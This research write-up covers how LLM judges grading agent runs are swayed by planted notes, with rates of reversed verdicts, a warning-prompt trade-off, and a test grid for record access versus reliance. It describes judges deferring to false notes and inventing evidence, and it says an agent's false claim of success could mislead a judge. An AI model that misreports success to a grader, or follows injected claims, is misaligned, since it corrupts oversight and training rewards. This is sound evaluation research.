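The note about the expert reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and it affected every judge on every dataset. In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and approved the work. When the note was added, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the agent.

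A panel of three language models compared the judges' behavior with and without the note. The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's to what the paper calls over-trust, in which the judge investigates as before, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. These percentages depend on the panel's interpretation, and Opus was on the panel and broke ties.

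The Claude judges' verdicts changed more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, possibly because difficult runs need more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

In a separate test with Sonnet, a note that stated something as fact had a much larger effect than one that asked the judge to check it. Claims from a domain expert had more effect than claims from another language-model judge, and claims that used "definitely" had more effect than claims that used "might". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. The note still had roughly half its effect when it was placed in the trajectory as one of the agent's own turns, so an agent's false claim of success could plausibly influence a judge in the same way.

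When Sonnet was told not to rely on earlier reviews, the note reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Suppose a judge is right about 80 runs out of 100 and every note contradicts it. Without the warning, the notes would reverse about 14 correct verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones. With it, they would reverse 4 and correct about 2. The warning is worthwhile in this example, but less so if the judge is often wrong and the reviewers are usually right. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it may work less well against other influences.

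Whether a judge can find a record and whether it relies on that record need separate tests. For the refund, the tester can combine two states of the refunds table with three versions of the surrounding text, while the agent's own messages stay the same:

| | No note | Note says the refund succeeded | Note says the refund failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund exists | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Refund is missing | Reject | Reject | Reject |

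These are the correct verdicts. Comparing the two rows under "No note" tests whether the judge has access to the record. If it accepts both, it may not have queried the table, or it may have misread the result. The log of its queries will usually show which. Comparing the columns within a row tests whether the judge relies on the record. A judge that gets the first column right but follows the note in the other two has access to the record but doesn't rely on it.

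The tester should include both notes that falsely report success and notes that falsely report failure. In Brown's study, false reports of failure did more damage on four of the five datasets, while false reports of success did more damage on software repair. For training, false reports of success are the greater danger because they can cause failed attempts to be rewarded. The tester should also repeat the assessments without any note, since a judge will sometimes change its verdict by chance in borderline cases. If it reverses 4% of its correct verdicts without a note and 18% with one, about 14 percentage points are due to the note.
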